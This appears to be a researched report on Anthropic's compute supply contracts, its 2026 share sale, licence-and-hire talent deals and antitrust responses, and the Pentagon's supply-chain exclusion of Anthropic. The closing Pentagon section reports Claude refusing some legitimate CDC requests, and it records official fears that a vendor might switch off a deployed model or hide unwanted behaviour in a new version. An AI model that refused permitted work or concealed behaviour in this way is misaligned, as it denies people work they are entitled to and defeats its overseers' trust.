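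The two companies have since enlarged the deal. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December. The 90-day clause still applies, but neither side can use it until the fixed periods end. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculated that one agreement could end by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. From December onwards, either company can therefore count on at most six months at the full fee, or about $19 billion. Anthropic would pay the $120.5 billion only if both companies stayed until 2029.

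SpaceX may well be Anthropic's most expensive supplier for now, with a fee of about $37 billion a year. Sean spread the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft evenly over their contracts and got about $34 billion a year for all three together. SpaceX, which will probably charge Anthropic the most in 2027, is also the supplier that can leave soonest.

Analysts disagree about whether such a contract makes Anthropic safer. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) raised the company's score for "compute independence" from 5.0 to 8.0 after the original SpaceX deal became public, because a contracted cost is easier to plan for than a fluctuating market price. It also warned that the supplier was a direct competitor and could use the 90-day clause too. The score should give that warning more weight, since a fixed price is of little use if the supplier ends the contract.

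### Suppliers that are also shareholders, resellers and competitors

*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports from Amazon's accounts that Amazon has invested about $13 billion in Anthropic and valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September. That valuation is more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud over ten years. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon can earn from its cut of the price, from supplying the computing power and from its shares in Anthropic.

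Amazon's gain appears as a loss in Anthropic's accounts because Anthropic records the convertible notes as debt at their current value, which rises with the company's value. The increase added $94.3 billion in charges in the first nine months of 2026, most of Anthropic's net loss of about $104 billion for the period. These charges required no cash and are a poor guide to the health of the business.

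Google's interests are more divided, because it sells Gemini to the same businesses. If a bank chooses Claude over Gemini, Google may still earn rent on its chips, a share of the sale and a gain on its stake in Anthropic. But its agreement with Anthropic caps that stake at 14.99 per cent, unless Google waives the cap. Google probably gains more when the bank chooses Gemini, because it keeps all the profit on Gemini but, under the cap, can claim at most about 15 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's profit.

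These holdings give the suppliers very little say in how Anthropic is run. Amazon's cap is 12 per cent, and both companies hold non-voting shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class of share as "primarily strategic business partners". Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters through a company of their own. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. The British regulator likewise found that Google lacked material influence over Anthropic.

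The suppliers have more power through their contracts. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, but it can withhold part of this money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion instalments as the compute capacity under its contract reaches agreed milestones. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of the older notes, which it could not convert without passing its 12 per cent cap. When the notes fall due, it may recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under certain contracts.

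A supplier can also hurt Anthropic by delivering late, even unintentionally. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule, as Sean noted. Anthropic may cancel whatever Microsoft fails to deliver and avoid paying for it, but it would then have to buy compute at short notice, as it did in the third quarter for $5.0 billion. Three months at SpaceX's original fee comes to $3.75 billion, so the SpaceX deal may explain most of that amount.

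### What several suppliers can and cannot do for Anthropic

Spreading orders among suppliers gives Anthropic bargaining power. If Google asks for too much when a contract is up for renewal, Anthropic can place more of its next order with Amazon or Microsoft. A supplier that treated Anthropic badly would lose fees and resale income to a competitor, and could also reduce the value of its own shares in Anthropic. Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so it has done much of the engineering needed to move.

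This works best for the next order and much less well when a supplier withdraws capacity that Anthropic is using. Once fully delivered, the SpaceX machines will cost $9.3 billion a quarter, close to the $9.9 billion Anthropic paid for all its compute and infrastructure between July and September. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace them, and the other suppliers have few machines to spare. Google itself rents from SpaceX. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose title gives the amount in Singapore dollars, reports a fee of US$920 million a month until mid-2029. A Google spokesperson said the deal would help the company meet demand.

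SpaceX could use the machines for Grok or easily lease them to someone else. In September it signed another customer for $1.11 billion a month, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) focuses on the contrast between Musk's public attacks on Claude and the money SpaceX collects from Anthropic. So far, the money has mattered more to SpaceX. It first asked for a short lease, but then agreed to supply far more capacity and gave up its right to end the agreement before 2027.

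Anthropic plans to reduce its dependence on the cloud companies by setting up its own data centres, leasing the building, the power and the chips separately. It would then no longer have to go through a competitor and pay that company's profit margin. But some of the power contracts run for 20 years, about four times as long as the chip leases, so Anthropic would have to fill those buildings with new chips several times or pay for them while they sit empty.

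### Long commitments and customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn's account of the prospectus. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, while its commitments for the twelve months from the end of September are $69.8 billion. Even if all the contracted revenue arrived within that year, it would cover only about 15 per cent of the payments.

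Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, that it expects its growth rate to decline, and that it may have to lower its prices. To make its income steadier, it now offers large customers a discount if they sign for several years with a fixed minimum, much as the cloud companies have done with Anthropic. As more customers accept the discount, Anthropic earns less from each unit of computing.

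The payments grow after the first year. Anthropic expects nearly half of the $895.4 billion to come due before the end of 2030, an average of a little over $100 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion. Revenue would have to rise by about half just to cover the average year's commitments, leaving nothing for staff or other expenses. At the third quarter's growth rate, that would take about three months. If growth stopped for a year or two, these fixed payments would put the company in serious trouble.

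Customers have so far used their freedom to buy more. Rijo reports from the amended prospectus that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Pejic cites an estimate from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic receives 55 per cent of business spending on language model APIs, nearly double the share of its closest rival. This estimate needs some caution because Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. These figures are good evidence that businesses want Claude now, but little evidence of what they will want in 2030, when several companies may offer equally good models at lower prices.

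Anthropic also has some room to adapt because it uses most of its compute for research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. If customers left, Anthropic could give the idle machines to its researchers, and if demand jumped, it could move machines from research to serving customers. Neither change would lower the bill, and repeatedly taking machines from researchers would eventually leave Anthropic with a weaker model to sell.

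### The share sale

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, above the expected range of $70 to $78, after increasing the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million. Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*), over 50% more than its May valuation of $965 billion (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*). A private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors outside the public offering, brought the total raised to $107 billion.

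Some professional investors thought the price was too high. Will Hobbs of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes", given how little anyone knows about the size of the market or how well Anthropic can defend its position. The shares rose on the first day, fell back to about $82 and then passed $110 on 1 December. At that price, Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion, the valuation many had hoped for at the start.

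The sale makes the suppliers' money much less important. Google and Amazon had offered up to $35 billion in further funding, subject to conditions on revenue and compute. Anthropic raised three times as much from investors who had no cloud service to sell it and no say over which chips it bought, although Google also had an option to buy shares alongside the offering. Anthropic can sell more shares later if its share price holds. The new money and the $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments it had at the end of September could cover its compute bills for more than two years without any revenue, ignoring other costs.

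A stock market listing also puts Anthropic under pressure from public shareholders. The company must now publish results every quarter, and poor results could lower the share price just when it needs to raise more money. Shareholders cannot replace the management, though, because the founders and the trust keep control. Competitors and suppliers can also read the results. Anthropic has withheld some of the most sensitive details, blacking out the prices of its chips and the revenue targets behind Google's funding before it published the contracts.

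### Who depends on whom

The suppliers have some hold on Anthropic. They own the machines, their contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for years, and one of them will soon be able to end its contract with three months' notice. But they have also built their plans around very few customers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) attributes 89 per cent of the value of signed compute contracts to the two companies, counting contracts at full value and including maximum amounts. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19 per cent of Amazon's unfilled cloud orders.

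Suppliers depend on Anthropic to very different degrees. Cape Fear Advisors found that the yearly value of the Anthropic contract equalled 1.5 per cent of revenue for Amazon, 2.1 per cent for Microsoft and 4.1 per cent for Google's parent, Alphabet. It equalled 39 per cent for Akamai and Broadcom, 63 per cent for SpaceX, and about 23 times revenue for Nscale, a young data centre company. Nscale therefore has very little power to press Anthropic. The three largest cloud companies could do without Anthropic's fees, but if Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose far more on its Anthropic shares than in fees.

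SpaceX's incentives are the hardest to judge. It sells a competing model, so it would gain more than most suppliers from a weaker Anthropic, and it can find other tenants as long as compute is scarce. The possibility that SpaceX will leave in 2027 is therefore the most serious threat in Anthropic's contracts. But leaving would mean giving up $37 billion a year, so SpaceX seems more likely to demand a higher fee than to evict Anthropic.

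If compute became plentiful, suppliers would need Anthropic more than it needed them, and SpaceX would have to lower its fee or risk losing its largest customer. But Anthropic's benefit would be limited, because the long contracts that protect it against a shortage would still require it to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft the full minimums while newer competitors rented the same machines for less.

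## How large companies hire away the leaders of smaller ones

A researcher can change employer within weeks, unlike a supplier of computing power, which a contract can bind for years. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce agreements that keep former staff from working for a competitor. In November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, who used the offer to get their chief executive reinstated and stayed at OpenAI. Four months later, Microsoft hired most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, and paid the company for a licence to its models. Amazon, Google and Nvidia have since made similar deals.

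### Inflection and Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. The company trained its own language models and offered a free chatbot called Pi, designed to be a friendly and emotionally perceptive companion. In 2023 it raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*. Microsoft was one of its investors and had given it a line of credit.

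On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that Suleyman would run a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Most of Inflection's 70 employees went with them. The two companies signed several agreements around the move, which Britain's competition regulator set out in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024):

- Microsoft received a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, so Inflection could still use it and license it to others.
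- Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims against Microsoft over the hiring.
- Microsoft enlarged Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
- Some of the people who had moved would give Inflection technical help for a transition period.

The CMA redacted the sums Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* reports a payment of $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for the waiver, citing an unnamed source. Microsoft did not want the deal to be seen as an acquisition, according to Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff*.

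Inflection used Microsoft's payment, together with cash it already had, to pay its investors $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar they had put in. Hu and Varghese reported for Reuters that the venture capital firms Greylock and Dragoneer were among those that got the higher rate. If everyone who invested in 2023 received at least $1.10 per dollar, the payout came to at least $1.43 billion. That is more than twice what Microsoft paid, so the rest would have had to come from money that Inflection had raised but not yet spent.

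The team that had set out to build a personal AI for everyone at Inflection now worked for Microsoft. Inflection survived under a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to selling its models to businesses, partly through Microsoft's cloud. Pi stayed online, but in August 2024 Inflection announced a cap on its use.

### How such a deal differs from a purchase

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires the parties to most acquisitions above $133.9 million to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, normally for 30 days, before closing. If the agencies investigate further, the wait can last many months. A start-up that is being bought may lose customers and staff in the meantime.

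The act covers acquisitions of shares or assets. The law firm Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) explains that a licence-and-hire deal avoids both. The large company takes only a non-exclusive licence to the technology, which still belongs to "what is effectively a shell company". The companies usually conclude that they don't have to notify regulators and can close the deal at once. Nvidia signed its agreement with the chip designer Groq in December 2025 and had paid $13.0 billion of the price by 25 January.

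The large company can also leave behind whatever it doesn't want. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark.

Ordinary employees can fare much worse in a licence-and-hire deal than in a purchase. In a purchase, the buyer normally pays every shareholder, including staff who have earned shares, and takes on the workforce, even if it later dismisses some of them. In a licence-and-hire deal, the larger company pays the start-up for the licence, and the start-up's board decides how much to pass on. An employee who gets no job offer may be left with shares in a company that has just lost its founders.

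### Windsurf's summer of 2025

Windsurf, formerly Codeium, sold an AI coding tool. It depended on other companies' models, and its customers particularly liked Anthropic's Claude. In early May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

The planned sale led Anthropic to cut Windsurf's access to Claude before OpenAI had paid anything. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of the company's direct access to its Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to save it for lasting customers. Both reasons are believable, but Anthropic was still withholding models that a future competitor needed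 while it had its own programming tool to sell.

OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf then failed, partly because Microsoft, through its rights to OpenAI's technology, would have gained access to Windsurf's too. ITPro's *OpenAI's plan to acquire AI coding startup Windsurf ended in disaster* also mentions tension between OpenAI and Microsoft as one reported cause.

On 11 July, the day the collapse became public, Google announced that it was hiring Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of researchers. Google said it was taking no stake in Windsurf and declined to discuss the price. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) reports a price of $2.4 billion, citing people familiar with the deal. That sum included several years of pay for the people who moved, according to EMARKETER's *Google and Cognition divvy up Windsurf to boost AI coding*,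 so it is hard to compare with OpenAI's $3 billion, and it is unclear how much reached Windsurf itself.

Most of the staff stayed at Windsurf, which still had its product and at least 350 business customers but no longer had its founders. Three days later, Cognition, the start-up that makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf's head of business, Jeff Wang, became chief executive. All employees received equity on a faster schedule than usual, in response to the complaint that Google's deal had left most of them out. But in August, The Information reported that Cognition had laid off about 30 of them and offered buyouts to the other 200 or so.

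Wang also announced that Windsurf was "friends with Anthropic again", VentureBeat reported. The timing, so soon after OpenAI dropped out, suggests that Windsurf's prospective owner had mattered more to Anthropic than the shortage of compute.

Within about ten weeks of the first report, Windsurf lost its most popular models, its buyer and its leaders, though none of the other companies needed to wish it harm. Anthropic was protecting its models from a competitor, OpenAI wanted a product for programmers, and Google wanted the engineers whom OpenAI had failed to get. Windsurf had to find a new owner over a weekend, whereas a larger company could have waited for a better offer or trained a replacement for Claude.

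### Other deals on the same pattern

Three US senators described a growing pattern of such deals in a letter to the FTC and the Justice Department (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026). The table lists the main deals besides Inflection and Windsurf. Adept built AI agents, Character.AI makes chatbots that play characters, Scale AI prepares training data, and Groq designs chips for running trained models.

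| Smaller company | Larger company and date | What the larger company got | Payment | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | Co-founders and a licence | Not disclosed | Informal FTC inquiry |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | Co-founders and a licence | About $2.7bn, according to press reports | Justice Department inquiry |
| Scale AI | Meta, June 2025 | Chief executive and a 49% stake | More than $14bn | Layoffs and lost customers |
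| Groq | Nvidia, December 2025 | Founder, president, other staff and a licence | $17.0bn | Justice Department inquiry |

Early reports put the Groq deal at $20 billion, and the senators used that number. Nvidia's annual filing lists $13.0 billion at closing and another $4.0 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

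In a variation on these deals, Meta bought shares in Scale AI instead of a licence. The deal shows how a company can be hurt even when it keeps its product and most of its staff. Scale was a neutral supplier that prepared data for AI developers, including Meta's competitors. After Scale's investors sold nearly half the company to Meta at a very high price, Google, its largest customer, cut ties, and many others did the same. Within weeks, Scale dismissed 200 employees and ended its work with 500 contractors.

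### Recruitment without a deal

A large company can also recruit people without paying their old employer. Meta did this on a large scale in 2025, when it set up a laboratory to pursue "superintelligence" under Alexandr Wang, Scale's former chief executive.

Outsiders can check very few of the reported sums, because listed companies publish the pay of only their most senior executives. Sam Altman said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was describing a competitor's offers, which can differ from what people eventually earn. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that offers of that size were for a small number of senior positions and were not plain signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved to Meta from OpenAI's Zurich office, publicly denied that they had received $100 million to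 sign.

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, was an early target. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. CNBC reported that Meta had tried to buy the company and, after Sutskever refused, recruited its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Gross left at the end of June, and Sutskever replaced him. The company had raised enough money from investors to be able to refuse Meta's offer. It had said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, so it had no customers to lose when Gross left.

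Thinking Machines Lab lost three of its co-founders to Meta and OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the company in early 2025 and raised $2 billion that July at a valuation of $12 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had proposed buying the company and then approached more than a dozen of its staff. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, reportedly received an offer that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch declined but joined Meta in October, on terms that neither side has published. In January 2026, two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI along with another researcher.

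The lab nevertheless released its first model six months later. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, which the lab trained from scratch and which customers can adapt through its own service. Constantin (2026) notes in *Thinking Machines Inkling* that the lab admits the model is not the best available. The company is therefore following the frontier, which costs less than leading it. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports negotiations at a valuation of at least $40 billion, more than three times that of July 2025. The talks may not have led to a round at that price, but investors were evidently willing to discuss one after three co-founders had left.

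Meta's experience also suggests that hiring researchers is not enough to build a large model business. More than a year after its hiring campaign, it still has no model business on the scale of its data centres.

### What regulators have done

The CMA was the first authority to publish a full decision on a licence-and-hire deal. It had to decide whether Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, since Inflection still existed and the deal gave Microsoft no shares in it.

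UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. The CMA reasoned that an enterprise means the activities of a business, regardless of which legal entity carries them out, and that a group of employees with their know-how can qualify if they can continue those activities. AI models go out of date quickly, so the people who develop them are the core of the business. Microsoft had hired nearly all of these people and obtained a licence that let them continue their old plans. The CMA added that hiring such a team "even without further assets" might be enough.

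The CMA counted ChatGPT towards Microsoft's share because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. This took Microsoft and Inflection's combined share of UK visits to chatbot sites above the 25 per cent required by the share-of-supply condition. Inflection contributed between zero and five percentage points.

After establishing that it could review the deal, the CMA cleared it in September 2024. Pi had few users and had struggled to keep them, competitors could easily copy its features, and potential business customers saw no advantage in Inflection's models over more established ones. Ronan Scanlan, a lawyer quoted in Steptoe (2024), objected that a vast number of companies might now have to assess whether their hiring amounts to a merger. That seems exaggerated for ordinary recruitment, because the CMA's reasoning depends on the hired team being able to carry on an existing business, but it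 is a fair warning to any company that hires an entire laboratory.

US authorities must decide separately whether the companies should have notified them of the deal and whether it harms competition, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The agencies can investigate and challenge a deal that harms competition even if no one had to notify them. FTC commissioner Mark Meador made this point in January 2026, when he warned against "creative deal structures", according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The next day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson announced that the agency was examining such deals, Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) reported.

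The duty to notify depends on what counts as an asset. Ferguson has asked when a hiring deal becomes an acquisition of assets or stock, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Federal rules already require the agencies to disregard any device meant to avoid notification and to look at the substance of the transaction. In March, the FTC's top antitrust official said these deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting, Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*. In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that his staff had become better at finding such deals before they closed and that he was studying whether existing law was sufficient.

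The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia and Groq may test the rule. The inquiry began soon after the companies announced their licensing deal, and the department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The case is difficult because antitrust law mainly concerns changes in who controls a company, and Nvidia did not gain control of Groq by taking a non-exclusive licence, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

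Nvidia's own accounts give the government some evidence that the company acquired a business and not just a licence. Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of the price, or 85 per cent, as goodwill and only $2.5 billion as technology. Goodwill is the part of a price that exceeds the value of everything the buyer can list separately, and US accounting rules allow a company to record it only when it acquires a business. In its quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) also listed the $3.96 billion it still owed for the licence as "purchase consideration". Competition law has its own definitions, so this does not prove that Nvidia broke the notification rules.

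Even a win for the government might change little. Reuters reported that the department could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. The maximum penalty for failing to notify was about $53,000 a day in 2025. A full year at that rate comes to $19 million, or about a tenth of 1 per cent of what Nvidia agreed to pay. A company in a hurry might reasonably choose to pay the fine rather than wait.

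### Repaid investors and missing competitors

Defenders of these deals point out that founders can leave anyway. When Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta, the company received no licence fee to pass on to its investors. Inflection's investors, by contrast, got their money back and a little more, after two years in which the company had failed to keep its users. The prospect of such an exit may also make people more willing to fund the next start-up. An Nvidia spokesperson called the Groq deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed".

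The technology does not necessarily disappear either. Groq's founder and other staff were to join Nvidia to "help advance and scale the licensed technology", a phrase Warren and colleagues quote in their letter. Nvidia has far more money for that work than Groq had.

Critics worry that the start-up might otherwise have become a competitor. According to Torys, Meador fears that companies may hire people "to preempt rivals from accessing" them, whether or not the companies have useful work for them. Research on ordinary acquisitions suggests that the buyer may not keep the staff it gains. *Predictable Exodus* (2018), by the economist J. Daniel Kim, compared workers who joined a company when it bought their start-up with similar people whom the company had hired directly. About 33 per cent of the acquired workers left within a year, against 12 per cent of the direct hires. Fewer people may leave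 after a licence-and-hire deal, because each of them has accepted an offer, whereas the acquired workers had not chosen their new employer.

Inflection is a poor example of the harm, because the CMA looked at its plans as well as its sales and found little that would have troubled larger companies. Groq is a much better example, because Nvidia already dominated the market for AI chips and Groq offered customers another way to serve their models. Losing Groq as a serious competitor could affect what every developer pays for compute. A regulator would have to use forecasts to show this, though, since a young company's sales rarely prove what it would have become.

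Ferguson has said the Biden administration's aggressive enforcement pushed companies into this workaround, according to Asianet Newsable. That may explain the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals, but the Windsurf and Groq deals came after that administration had left office. Such deals are attractive under any government because they are fast and let the larger company choose which employees to take.

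## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In early 2026, the US government moved to stop buying from Anthropic and to make other companies stop dealing with it too. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to drop the company, and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, declared it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in San Francisco, where the court blocked the ban for the rest of the government, but lost in Washington, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude in November 2026.

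### A contract with two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

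Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave its ordinary customers. The Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing either limit.

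In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

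Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal warfare by itself, an objection that could lapse as the models improve. He also argued that a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans from surveillance, because AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. That problem would get worse as the models improve. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

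On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defence needs. The two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

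### The ban and OpenAI's agreement

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

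This ban on commercial activity was the most dangerous part of the announcement for Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and they also supply most of the computing power Anthropic has under long contracts. Read literally, the order required them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon's business, but it could not have served any customers without data centres.

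Civilian agencies obeyed Trump within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The Treasury followed on Monday 2 March.

OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Hegseth's January order covered all AI contracts, so OpenAI presumably had to accept the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" as well. In a memo to staff that The Information later published, Amodei called this layer "safety theater" and wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and not supporting Trump.

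Amodei had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so he was hardly a neutral judge of OpenAI's contract. A technical safeguard could in principle restrict the military more than Anthropic's clauses did, because software can block requests that a clause can only prohibit. The protection OpenAI's arrangement provides depends on what the software blocks and whether the Pentagon can have it changed.

On 2 March, Michael described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security in the memo that justified the designation. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within two days of the notice, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and extended the prohibition to defence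 contracts.

### The two supply-chain laws

Hegseth relied on two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to break into classified military networks. The newer one, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

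| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of any executive agency, for that agency's purchases |
| Where the risk comes from | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| What it covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology more broadly |
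| Finding required | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To Congress | To Congress and to the company, which has 30 days to respond; an agency head can delay the company's notice in urgent cases |
| Court | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days |

Either law lets the Pentagon exclude a company from the work it covers, both as a direct supplier and as a subcontractor. A defence contractor that writes software for a command system may therefore have to remove Claude from it. Section 3252 does not let the defence secretary exclude a company from civilian agencies or forbid contractors to use its products in unrelated work. The Pentagon's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity had no basis in any statute.

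The Pentagon could also have stopped using Claude without either law. It can let a contract end, choose another supplier or write new requirements into its next tender. A supply-chain designation goes further because it also affects contractors' choice of suppliers and marks the company as a security danger in the eyes of its other customers.

The government's position was stronger under the 2018 act because that act refers to "any person" rather than an "adversary", a term that is hard to apply to an American company openly arguing about its contract. However, the act still lists the risks as sabotage, malicious functions and manipulation.

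### Trust in the vendor and retaliation for speech

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if the company felt someone had crossed its limits. He also accused Anthropic of wanting an approval role in operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a particular operation while talking to a software contractor.

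The lawsuit discredited the fear that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or switch it off, and the model does not change by itself. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against this account. By the end of March, Michael was instead warning that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a future version.

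The government's better argument holds even if no one intends sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued that a supplier creates uncertainty for commanders whenever it reserves control over lawful uses of a tool they depend on. An officer planning an operation has to know that the software will work. If its maker has strong views about what the military should do, those views may influence its training, and nobody can check by reading the model's parameters.

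A similar but smaller problem arose in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice. The episode shows that safety restrictions can interfere with legitimate government work even when everyone means well. But the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not the one Anthropic built for national security customers.

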